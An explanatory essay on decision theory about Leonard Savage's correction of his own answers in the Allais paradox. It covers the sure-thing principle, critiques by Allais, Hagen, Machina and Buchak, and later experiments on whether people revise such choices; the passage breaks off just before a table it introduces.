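# Savage's correction of his own choices in the Allais paradox

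## What did Savage first choose, and how did he change his mind?

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1952. Leonard Jimmie Savage, an American statistician who was then finishing an axiomatic version of that theory, violated it too. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (first edition 1954), Savage (1972) reported his answers, showed that they conflicted with his theory, and explained why he had since changed one of them. He called the change the correction of an error, and decision theorists have argued ever since about whether it was one.

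### The four gambles

Savage restated Allais's example in dollars. In Situation 1 a person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and in Situation 2 between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

The sums are deliberately large. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, suggest multiplying them by ten for a rough sense of their value in 2020 money.

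Savage immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which is the Allais pattern. He explained sympathetically why people choose this way. In Situation 1, Gamble 1 gives them a large fortune for certain, and the chance of a very large one doesn't seem worth even a small risk of ending with nothing. In Situation 2, the chances of winning are nearly the same, 11% against 10%, so they choose the much bigger prize. Savage thought that a reader who didn't feel inclined to choose this way probably would after trying a few other prizes and probabilities.

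### Why no utilities fit the Allais pattern

An old rule for valuing a gamble is to multiply each sum of money by its probability and add up the results. By that rule Gamble 2 is worth $695,000 and Gamble 1 only $500,000, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 breaks it. Daniel Bernoulli gave the rule up in the eighteenth century, and Savage retells one of his reasons, which is that a pauper holding a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing could sensibly sell it for 9,000. Bernoulli proposed averaging the money's worth to the person, which economists call utility, instead of the money itself. Since an extra dollar usually means less to people the richer they are, a person can consistently turn down the gamble with the higher average payout.

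The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave Bernoulli's idea a firmer basis by showing that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms ranks those gambles by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. The preferences determine these utilities except for the zero and unit of the scale, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Savage derived the probabilities as well as the utilities from a person's preferences, so his theory also covers bets on elections or horses, where no probabilities are given.

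Expected utility theory thus leaves people free to value $2,500,000 as much or as little as they like. To convict the Allais pattern one has to show that no assignment of utilities whatever would produce it, and the proof takes a few lines. Write u($500,000) for the utility of $500,000, and so on. A preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 requires

u($500,000) > 0.10u($2,500,000) + 0.89u($500,000) + 0.01u($0).

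Take 0.89u($500,000) from both sides:

0.11u($500,000) > 0.10u($2,500,000) + 0.01u($0).

A preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 requires

0.10u($2,500,000) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($500,000) + 0.89u($0).

Take 0.89u($0) from both sides:

0.10u($2,500,000) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($500,000).

The two results contradict each other. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $500,000 has a utility of 1, then Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2 only if winning $2,500,000 has a utility below 1.1, and Gamble 4 is better than Gamble 3 only if that utility is above 1.1. Ordinary caution about money, meaning a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows, can therefore explain either answer alone but not both.

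### The sure-thing principle, P2 and the independence axiom

The algebra shows that either some part of the theory or one of the answers must be given up, but not which part of the theory is involved. Identifying that part requires the principle that Savage thought the most persuasive of his foundations.

Savage introduced what he called the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property and believes that the next presidential election will affect its value. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option knowing that an event occurs, and would also prefer it knowing that the event does not occur, you should prefer it when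 you do not know. Apart perhaps from the assumption that preferences form a consistent ranking, Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic "that finds such ready acceptance".

However, Savage did not make the principle an axiom, because it refers to what a person would prefer *knowing* something, and knowledge is not among the basic terms of his system. Those terms are states of the world, consequences, acts (each act assigns a consequence to every state) and preferences between acts. He called the principle a loose one that suggests formal postulates, and he based P2 on it.

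Suppose we ask which of two acts a person prefers given that some event occurs. What the acts would yield if the event did not occur should not matter, so we can change both acts to yield the same result in that case and see which the person then prefers. This gives a definite answer only if the preference stays the same whichever common result we choose. P2 assumes that a preference between two acts does not depend on what they yield in states where they yield the same result.

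In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) illustrate P2 with a race between three horses. One bet pays $100 if horse A wins, and another pays $100 if horse B wins. If both bets are changed to also pay $100 if horse C wins, P2 requires someone who preferred the bet on A to the bet on B to prefer "A or C" to "B or C", since the change is the same for both. They also point out that the businessman is a poor illustration of P2. He compares two acts, buying and not buying, and finds one better whichever way the election goes, which decision theorists call dominance. P2 compares two *pairs* of acts and requires that the person rank them alike, so one can accept the businessman's reasoning and still want an argument for P2.

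The independence axiom is the counterpart of P2 for lotteries whose probabilities are given. It requires that the ranking of two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. That is, p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r, for any lottery r and any α between 0 and 1. Savage proved a condition of this form from his own postulates. But P2 and the independence axiom are not equivalent, and Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, finds that participants in the early debate, including Allais, often treated them as the same.

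Because Allais stated his example in bare probabilities, it directly challenges the independence axiom. Let L be a lottery with 10 chances in 11 of $2,500,000 and 1 in 11 of nothing. Gamble 1 is an 11% chance of $500,000 mixed with an 89% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 2 is an 11% chance of L mixed with an 89% chance of $500,000. Gambles 3 and 4 replace the 89% chance of $500,000 with an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, the 89% part drops out of both comparisons, leaving $500,000 against L each time, so a person who prefers the $500,000 in one comparison must prefer it in the other. Mongin notes that the argument also assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances.

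### Paris, May 1952

Savage presented a draft of his axioms at a conference on the theory of risk, held in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952 by the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, the French national research organisation. Paul Samuelson of MIT also defended expected utility, with some heat, though he was a recent convert. Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, records that Samuelson had written three papers against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in the spring of 1950. The opposition came mainly from Allais and two other Frenchmen, Massé and Morlat.

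The participants disagreed about whether a *rational* person should conform to expected utility. Savage had presented his axioms as principles that nobody would deliberately violate. According to Mongin, who studied the proceedings, nearly everyone except Milton Friedman was ready to grant that real people often depart from the theory. Allais remarked in the discussion that Savage conceded this, and Savage did not object. Mongin's evidence indicates that Savage was already defending his theory as a standard for choice when Allais confronted him. This matters for understanding his later correction, because it is evidence against some historians' suggestion that he began to treat the theory as a standard, and no longer as a description, only because Allais's counterexamples forced him to.

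We know Savage's answers from his own account, but the story that he gave them to Allais over lunch is a plausible reconstruction. Savage wrote only that he gave his answers when the two situations "were first presented" to him. He mentioned no lunch or conversation, though a footnote credits the example to Allais and refers to a somewhat earlier one by Georges Morlat. Dietrich and colleagues, relying on the work of historians, repeat the familiar story that Allais put the two situations to Savage during a lunch break at the conference, and that Savage's answers violated his own axiom. The proceedings do not mention the paradox, and Allais first printed it in 1953, in a memoir he had worked on during the summer after the conference. Mongin reports that the historians Jallais and Pradier accept the tradition of a private exchange on the fringes of the meeting and think it unlikely that the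 paradox circulated any earlier.

The proceedings contain an example from Morlat with the same structure as Allais's. One choice is between a 1% and a 2% risk of the guillotine, and the other is between a 49% and a 50% risk. In both, the riskier option also brings an even chance of a million francs, while the safer one offers two thousand. Many people Morlat asked took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, and he did not think them unreasonable.

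### A hundred lottery tickets

P2 cannot apply to gambles described only by their probabilities, because such descriptions don't include states of the world. Savage supplied the states with a lottery of a hundred numbered tickets, all equally likely to be drawn. He offered this as *one* way of realising the four gambles, and Allais later disputed, among other points, whether he was entitled to choose it.

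| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The chances are the same as before. For instance, Gamble 2 pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500,000 on ten and $500,000 on the other eighty-nine.

Savage began with tickets 12 to 100. If one of these is drawn, Gambles 1 and 2 both pay $500,000, and Gambles 3 and 4 both pay nothing, so his choice makes no difference in either situation. He therefore set those tickets aside and considered only tickets 1 to 11. Without the last column of the table, the row for Gamble 1 is identical to the row for Gamble 3, and the row for Gamble 2 is identical to the row for Gamble 4, so both situations present the same choice.

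The remaining question, the subsidiary decision, is whether he would sell an outright gift of $500,000 for what he calls a "10-to-1 chance" of $2,500,000. He means odds of ten to one in his favour, since ten of the eleven tickets pay the larger prize. Savage thought the conclusion that both choices depend on this question had some claim to objectivity, but his answer to it was a matter of "purely personal taste". He found that he would rather keep the gift. He therefore preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, as he had from the start, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, reversing his original choice.

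Pawitan and Lee ask why he reversed that preference and not the one between Gambles 1 and 2, since the principle requires only that the two answers match. On Savage's account, the choice was a matter of taste. Someone who would sell the gift could follow every step of his reasoning and end up preferring Gambles 2 and 4, reversing the answer that Savage kept.

Savage's preference was very cautious. A 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000 is worth about $2,270,000 on average, and he preferred $500,000 for certain. On the scale used earlier, where $500,000 has a utility of 1, this means $2,500,000 has a utility below 1.1 for him, so the further $2,000,000 adds less than a tenth of the utility of the first $500,000. To be consistent, he must then give up four fifths of the prize in Situation 2 for one extra percentage point of probability. At first he understandably thought this was a bad bargain.

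### How a preference can be an error

Savage wrote that he could "still feel an intuitive attraction" to his original answers, though he was no longer prepared to stand by them. Earlier in the book, he describes an inconsistency that he resolved more completely. When he notices that he has preferred one act to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, he feels uncomfortable, much as he does when he catches himself in contradictory beliefs. On inspection, he finds that he no longer holds at least one of the three preferences.

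For Savage, the main use of his postulates was "to police my own decisions for consistency", but he did not think they should automatically override his first impressions. He held that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory of how to choose must look conscientiously for situations in which it seems to lead him astray. In each, he must decide on reflection whether to keep his first impression or accept what the theory implies. Savage added that deduction will usually be of little help. In his own example, he could deduce that his two answers and the theory were inconsistent, but not which to give up.

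Savage accepts that the test could have counted against the sure-thing principle. He says that anyone who still holds preferences that conflict with the principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify it. He cites Bernoulli, who gave up the rule of average money for that of utility because of such a conflict. Earlier in the book, he imagines a perfectly logical critic who says that the postulates offend his taste and that he would sooner follow his taste. Savage admits that he could not really refute this critic. He could only report what happened when he examined his own preferences.

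Savage knew that the word "error" needed some defence. He allowed that in an important sense preferences are entirely subjective and cannot be mistaken, but he thought that in a subtler sense they could be. He explained this with an example in which nothing is uncertain. A car costs $2,134.56 without a radio and $2,228.41 with one, and the man who is buying it is inclined to pay for the radio because the extra cost seems trifling next to the price of the car. Savage says the man realises he has made an error when he reflects that, if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 to have a radio put in it.

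In both the car purchase and the gambles, a difference that looks negligible as part of something large ($93.85 on the price of a car, or a 90% chance of getting nothing as against 89%) looks considerable when considered separately. Dietrich and colleagues point out that, for Savage, the man's error is his inclination to pay for the radio, not the clash between that inclination and his unwillingness to buy one separately. Likewise, Savage's own error, by his account, was to prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and he noticed it because his preferences violated P2. They also observe that he doesn't explain in either case why the separate comparison is the one to trust. The man could instead conclude that since $93.85 is trifling to someone who can spend two thousand dollars on a car, he should have been willing to buy the radio all along.

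## Does Savage's argument show that his first choices were mistaken?

Savage trusted the comparison that leaves out tickets 12 to 100, but his critics deny that a rational person has to trust it. If a person may reasonably care what those eighty-nine tickets pay, then Situations 1 and 2 are different choices and can have different answers.

### Allais's prudent person

Most of the Paris conference had conceded that real people depart from expected utility. In Mongin's reconstruction of the 1953 article, Allais therefore asked only whether a rational person must conform to it. Allais thought that citing axioms could not settle this, because one can also ask whether a rational person must accept the axioms. His own definition of rationality had only three requirements. A rational person ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and prefers one option to another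 if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some level. The Allais pattern violates none of these. For instance, Gamble 2 gives a better chance than Gamble 1 of winning $2,500,000 but a worse chance of winning at least $500,000, so the third requirement doesn't determine which to choose.

An opponent could call this definition as arbitrary as the axioms. Allais therefore also appealed to the choices of people generally considered rational, in particular those of a very prudent person. Such a person insists on a guaranteed fortune when one is offered. When none is, they can follow a bolder rule, such as choosing the option with the highest average payout.

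Allais also had a more general reason, which he gave when discussing another example. He held that the chances in a gamble complement one another, so nobody can value them one at a time. An 11% chance of $500,000 makes that prize certain if the other 89% also brings $500,000, but leaves it unlikely if the other 89% brings nothing.

The best answer to this is Samuelson's defence of independence at the conference. He argued, as Savage did with the tickets, that a prize both gambles pay gives no reason to prefer either. Ordinary goods complement each other because people use them together, as they do a left and a right shoe, but nobody collects the prizes on two different tickets. Allais replied that Samuelson was judging the gamble as if part of the draw had already taken place. In Mongin's translation, "the ex post reasoning eliminates an essential component", which is the way the chances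 combine before the draw. Both men had a point, because the person will receive only one prize but has to choose while any of the hundred tickets could still be drawn. Samuelson did not show that the second fact is irrelevant to a rational person, and Allais's evidence that it matters was mainly that prudent people feel it does.

Mongin concludes that rationality neither requires nor forbids prudence and a concern for complementary chances, just as it neither requires nor forbids a particular shape of utility curve. On that view, Allais showed at most that a rational person *may* choose as he did, but this would be enough to show that the Allais pattern is not a mistake. Mongin also finds a more personal standard in Allais's writings, by which rational people make their choices follow general rules they are prepared to defend, and do not change their minds later, even when an opponent challenges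 them. Allais cited himself as an example. By this standard, the same pair of answers could be rational for Allais, who stood by them, but not for Savage, who gave one of them up.

### Hagen's rearranged tickets

In 1972 Ole Hagen, a Norwegian economist, objected to the ticket table itself. The probabilities do not determine which tickets carry which prizes, and Savage had chosen a convenient layout. Hagen moved Gamble 4's prize to tickets 91 to 100 and left the other three gambles unchanged.

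| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Gamble 4, rearranged | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |

Gamble 4 still gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000. But if we set aside tickets 12 to 90, on which Gambles 3 and 4 now agree, Gamble 3 pays $500,000 on eleven of the remaining tickets and Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 on the other ten. The choice is then between roughly a 52% chance of the smaller prize and a 48% chance of the larger one, which is very different from choosing between a gift and a risk of losing it. Allais took up the objection in 1979, and Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious because of it.

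The objection is weaker than this suggests. Someone who cares only about the probabilities of the prizes must value the two versions of Gamble 4 equally, since they give the same chances. If Savage's table gives this person a good reason to prefer Gamble 3 to the original Gamble 4, then by transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and values B and C equally must prefer A to C) they must also prefer Gamble 3 to the rearranged version. One table that shows the reason is enough, even if the rearranged table doesn't show it.

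To resist the conclusion, Hagen and Allais must therefore deny that Savage's own table gives a good reason, which means denying the sure-thing principle. Otherwise they must give up transitivity or the assumption that only probabilities matter. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposes refocusing the debate between Allais and Savage on those two assumptions. Allais could not easily reject either, because he included consistent ranking in his definition of rationality and described his gambles by their probabilities alone. The rearrangement is fully convincing only to someone who compares each prize with what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket, and who therefore cares which tickets carry the prizes.

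### Choosing after part of the draw

Allais complained that his opponents reasoned as if part of the draw were over. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned the Allais choices into two-stage decisions, in which part of the draw really is over before the person chooses. Suppose the organiser of Savage's lottery first announces whether the winning ticket is among numbers 12 to 100. If it is, the person gets nothing and the lottery ends. If it is not, the person makes the subsidiary decision between the gift and the risk.

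```
                         ┌─ 89%: tickets 12–100 ──> $0
Organiser's announcement ┤
                         └─ 11%: tickets 1–11 ──> person chooses

├─ $500,000

└─ 10 in 11: $2,500,000

1 in 11:  $0
```

Planning to take the risk at the second stage amounts to choosing Gamble 4, and planning to take the gift amounts to choosing Gamble 3. Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 but shares Savage's taste for the gift will plan, before the announcement, to take the risk. If the announcement is favourable, they will prefer the gift and drop the plan. Their choices then amount to Gamble 3, which they had ranked lower. Such a person lacks dynamic consistency, which means carrying out at each later choice point the plan one preferred at the start.

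People who would rather take the risk in the subsidiary decision have the same trouble in Situation 1, where tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000. If they have the Allais pattern, they plan on Gamble 1, but when they hear that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, they exchange their $500,000 for the risk and end up with Gamble 2. Whichever way they make the subsidiary decision, people with the Allais pattern don't carry out one of their two plans.

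Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, identify two assumptions behind this kind of charge. One is consequentialism (not the moral theory of the same name), which holds that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The other is reduction, under which a person values a plan exactly as much as the one-off gamble with the same results. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, presents a version of a result that Peter Hammond proved in the 1980s. In this version, if a person satisfies both assumptions and their preferences form a consistent and continuous ranking, they always keep to their original plan if and only if those preferences obey the independence axiom.

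The economist Mark Machina gave up consequentialism, calling it "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-EU maximizers reject" in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Separability means that a person can value one branch of the tree without looking at the others. Someone with the Allais pattern does not value gambles this way, so we shouldn't expect them to start once the organiser has spoken. On Machina's account, a person who reaches the second stage has borne an 89% risk of getting nothing, and that risk still counts although it did not come about. The person therefore still sees the options as parts of the original gambles, an 11% chance of $500,000 against a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and takes the risk as planned. This requires no willpower, because the preference has not changed.

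Machina's best-known illustration is of a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The coin lands heads, so the gift goes to Abigail. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the gift, and asks her to toss again. She answers that he has had his chance. Most people would agree with her, although she is letting a toss that is already over affect her choice.

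However, the mother has a reason for looking back that a gambler seems to lack. She wants to be fair, and whether it is fair to give Abigail the gift depends on how Abigail won it. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a fair toss benefits both children by giving each a chance, and that the mother would spoil this benefit by disregarding the result. If she were willing to toss once more when Benjamin lost, his overall chance would be three quarters and Abigail's one quarter. Somebody alone with a lottery ticket has no such obligation to take account of what might have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson see this limit in a related case, a bet on an urn whose mix of colours is unknown. They find no strong grounds there for rejecting consequentialism, because the bettor gains nothing lasting by sticking to the earlier plan. The same seems true of a person who has just heard that the winning ticket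 is among the first eleven and would now like the $500,000.

Etchart-Vincent also doubts whether people can live by Machina's rule. The few experiments available when she wrote suggested that people mostly choose by looking ahead and systematically depart from their plans. Looking back also makes decisions harder to calculate. A consequentialist can start from the last choice and work backwards, whereas Machina's agent may have to compare every complete plan with every other. Machina does show that someone can have the Allais pattern and still carry out every plan, but it is less clear why a gambler would want to.

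The mother's case also suggests a way to keep expected utility, by counting "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Abigail gets the gift". Similarly, the Allais pattern is consistent with expected utility if "nothing, after refusing a sure fortune" is enough worse than plain nothing. If the three money prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, this special nothing must have a utility below −9. But if a theorist may add such outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice could violate the theory.

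### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), keeps the outcomes unchanged and changes the formula. Her dispute with Savage, like Allais's, is about what is rational. Ahmed notes in a review of the book, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, that she accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference but denies that it is necessary.

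In her theory a person has utilities, probabilities and also a risk function r, which sets how much the chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts. For a gamble with three outcomes, from the worst x₁ to the best x₃, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)],

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂ and P₃ is the probability of getting x₃. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the person is sure to reach, and add each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, meaning that it rises slowly at first and steeply near certainty, then possible improvements count for less than their probabilities and the guaranteed minimum counts for more.

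Let the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². Gamble 2 then scores r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, just below Gamble 1's score of 1. The middle column below shows the other results. The last column uses a second convex function, with r(0.10) = 0.05, r(0.11) = 0.055, r(10/11) = 0.4545 and r(0.99) = 0.90.

| | r(p) = p² | Second function |
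|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.9901 | 0.95 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.0121 | 0.055 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| $500,000 outright | 1 | 1 |
| 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000 | 1.65 | 0.91 |

Both agents have the Allais pattern, but the agent with r(p) = p² would take the risk in the subsidiary decision, because the risk has a value of 1.65 and the gift a value of 1. If Savage persuaded this agent to set aside tickets 12 to 100, the agent would keep the preference for Gamble 4 and reverse the preference for Gamble 1, which Savage kept. With r(p) = p², Gamble 4 beats Gamble 3 and the risk beats the gift under the same condition, that $2,500,000 has a utility above 1.21, so those two choices always agree.

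The second function comes closer to Savage. It halves every probability up to 10/11 and then climbs steeply, so that going from 99% to certainty counts for as much as going from 0 to 20%. This agent would keep the gift, as Savage would, and would still prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Any utility for $2,500,000 between 1.1 and 2.2 gives these results, whereas expected utility theory would require the utility to be both above and below 1.1. Under a single rule, the agent thus has both of Savage's first preferences and also his preference for keeping the gift, which led him to correct one of them.

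Buchak rejects the step in which Savage sets aside tickets 12 to 100. She holds that people must decide for themselves how much the chance of a better result makes up for a worse minimum, and that this judgment depends on the gamble as a whole. When tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000, Gamble 1 guarantees $500,000, while Gamble 2 could pay nothing. When those tickets pay nothing, both Gamble 3 and Gamble 4 could pay nothing. So these eighty-nine tickets affect how the two options in each pair compare, even though they pay the same under both. This is close to what Allais meant by complementary chances, but Buchak's formula specifies exactly which preferences a concern for the whole gamble allows.

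### What it costs to give up the sure-thing principle

The philosopher R. A. Briggs objected in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that people who follow Buchak's theory when making several choices in a row can end up with a strategy that does worse than another available strategy in every possible state of the world.

The agent with the second function shows how this can happen. In the two-stage lottery, this agent prefers Gamble 4 beforehand but foresees taking the gift if the choice comes. Left alone, the agent will get Gamble 3, which scores 0.055 against 0.10. So it is worth paying a small fee, say $1,000, to anyone who can force the agent to take the risk at the second stage. But then the agent is $1,000 poorer, whichever ticket wins, than if it had simply planned to take the risk and done so. For a similar reason this agent would rather make the choice before the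 organiser's announcement than after it, although the information is free and true. (Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility with money pumps, in which a series of trades leaves the agent with a sure loss.)

Briggs also objected that Buchak's agents lose a valuable way of simplifying decisions. Someone who accepts the sure-thing principle can choose between the options on tickets 1 to 11 without knowing what the other tickets pay. The agent with the second function needs to know, because it prefers the safe option if the other tickets pay $500,000 and the risky one if they pay nothing. Outside a lottery, the equivalent of the other tickets is everything that might go well or badly regardless of the decision, including the person's health and job, and nobody can list all of that before buying insurance.

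In a reply published the same year, *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak held that these arguments do not show her agents to be irrational, though she granted that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. That distinction is fair. The $1,000 is wasted only if the agent would reliably have taken the risk without paying it, as the kind of agent Machina describes would. People also pay slimming clubs to hold them to their plans, and we do not conclude that they were wrong to want to lose weight. But a dieter can dismiss a later craving as a lapse, whereas Buchak's agent cannot dismiss its later preference for the gift, because the theory it follows counts both that preference and the earlier one as reasonable. The agent is therefore paying to stop one reasonable preference from defeating another.

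## Do other people correct themselves as Savage did?

If the sure-thing principle is as compelling as Savage believed, other people who reflect on such gambles should tend to change their answers as he did. Experimenters have tested this with more than a thousand people. Some corrected themselves and many did not, and the proportions vary a good deal with how the experimenter has people reflect.

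### How the old preference disappeared

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct Savage's change of mind in four stages. He began with the preferences he had formed quickly from the list of probabilities. Looking at the ticket table, he then formed two conditional attitudes. He preferred Gamble 3 if one of the first eleven tickets wins and was indifferent if any other does. He reasoned from these to a preference for Gamble 3 overall. He now had two opposite preferences about the same pair of gambles, and in the last stage he lost the older one.

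In Dietrich and colleagues' reconstruction, the old preference faded, as Savage's circular preferences did when he inspected them. They do not think reasoning removed it, because they follow the philosopher John Broome, who holds that reasoning leads from a person's existing attitudes to a new one and cannot end in the absence of an attitude.

Broome also complains that writers on rationality describe what it requires and then assume that anyone who believes the description can reason their way to complying. Believing that I ought to prefer Gamble 3 does not make me prefer it. Savage avoids this difficulty because P2 is not one of his premises. He thinks about tickets and prizes, and the step from them to his conclusion seems right to him. Dietrich and colleagues therefore find nothing wrong with his reasoning and take it as an example of how someone can come to satisfy an axiom.

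It is harder to explain why the old preference faded and not the new one. Savage's reasoning did not in itself make the new preference more secure, because he reasoned from his taste for keeping the gift, which was as immediate a reaction as his first liking for Gamble 4. Dietrich and colleagues think the outcome depended on his approval of the ticket table as the proper way to look at the gambles. His approval is easy to understand, since he had built his theory out of states and consequences and derived the probabilities from them. Someone without his theory might follow him through the first three stages and then lose the new preference, or might lose the old one but regain it the next time they read the list of probabilities.

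For this reason Dietrich and colleagues deny that Savage's example helps economists who want to correct other people's errors. Defenders of "nudges", policies that steer choices without forbidding any, often say that nudges lead people to what they would choose with full attention, information and self-control. Savage seems to have had all three when he preferred Gamble 4. Allais's description gave every prize and probability, and nothing suggests that Savage misread it or acted against his better judgment. He may have overlooked the subsidiary decision, but noticing it only gave him a second preference that conflicted with the first, and an outsider could not have told from the conflict which he would reject.

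### Gilboa's test

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that a choice is irrational for a person who wants to change it after being shown the analysis of it. An outsider could find this out by asking the person. Under this test, as under the personal standard in Allais's own writings, the same answer can be irrational for Savage and rational for Allais. Gilboa wanted decision theorists to "preach" the classical theory, and to consider it successful as a standard for choice if their listeners then wished to choose differently.

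People who don't understand the analysis will usually not want to change anything, so they pass the test as rational along with those who understand it and disagree. Savage would not have let such a test settle the matter anyway. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he gave the sure-thing principle a status like that of a rule of logic, and that he could legitimately go on defending it to people who had rejected it after careful thought. But he also said that hardly any other principle of decision is so readily accepted, and that claim can be checked.

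### Arguing with people about their gambles

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon made an early attempt to find out whether other people correct themselves. According to *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), he gave people decisions in which they were likely to violate various axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Such a conversation can bring out people's reasons, but they may also change their answers out of embarrassment because they are talking to an expert on decisions.

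In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people hypothetical questions based on Allais's, then gave each of them a written argument against their answers. Dietrich and colleagues report that 59% gave the Allais pattern at first, and that the others chose the safer gamble both times. Those with the Allais pattern read a defence of the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S, and the rest read a defence of the Allais pattern by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their answers. Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's, but there were too few participants for the difference to be meaningful.

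In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) credit the economists Humphrey and Kruse with confirming the result to modern standards in papers from 2024 and 2025. For the 2024 paper, Humphrey and Kruse recruited 147 people through the University of Osnabrück and paid them according to one of their choices, picked at random. The two relevant choices had the structure of Savage's table. Strips of numbered tickets showed the prizes, and in each choice tickets 26 to 100 paid the same under both options. Participants worked through thirty problems, then saw these two again alongside their answers and an argument for answering differently.

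At first 87 people complied with P2 and 60 violated it. The 60 violators then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to complying. The 87 who had complied read Allais's argument, and 31 of them switched to the Allais pattern and two to the reverse pattern (the risky option where the common prize is large, the safe one where it is not). That left 86 people complying, one fewer than before.

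The kind of violation changed, which the total does not show. Before the arguments, violations were not significantly more common in Allais's direction than in the reverse, which nobody seems to have tried to justify. Afterwards, 50 people had the Allais pattern and only 11 had the reverse. Half of the 32 people persuaded by Savage's argument had started with the reverse pattern, so they were correcting choices that Allais would not have defended either. Among those who, like Savage, started with the Allais pattern, 16 changed to comply and 17 kept it.

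Allais's argument moved about twice as many people to the Allais pattern (31) as Savage's moved away from it (16), but more people read Allais's argument. Savage's persuaded a larger share of its readers, 53% against 36%. Some of the movement in both directions may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people often answer differently when they meet the same question twice. The figures are fairly clear evidence against the idea that a short statement of the sure-thing principle is enough to persuade most people and keep them persuaded. Herweg and colleagues report that participants in the 2025 paper also often kept to their violations.

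### Holding people to rules they have endorsed

Unlike these participants, Savage had accepted P2 before he met Allais's gambles, so his answers conflicted with a commitment of his own. Nielsen and Rehbeck put people in a similar position. They explained six axioms to 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, using coloured circles to stand for gambles with prizes of up to $30. With real money at stake, participants decided for each axiom whether to let it determine a choice for them, without knowing which gambles it would apply to, or to make that choice themselves.

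For the independence axiom, 83% of participants let the rule determine their choices. Participants then made their own choices among gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier participants tended to violate the axioms on them. Of those who had endorsed independence, 75% violated it at least once. These people then saw the rule next to the choices that violated it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

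Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, to test whether people would accept any rule an experimenter gave them. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers p to q should choose the mixture containing q. Only 14% endorsed this rule. They later repeated the test of independence and its opposite online, with 500 participants. The table shows what people did about each violation of a rule they had endorsed. The percentages are shares of violations, and one person could have several.

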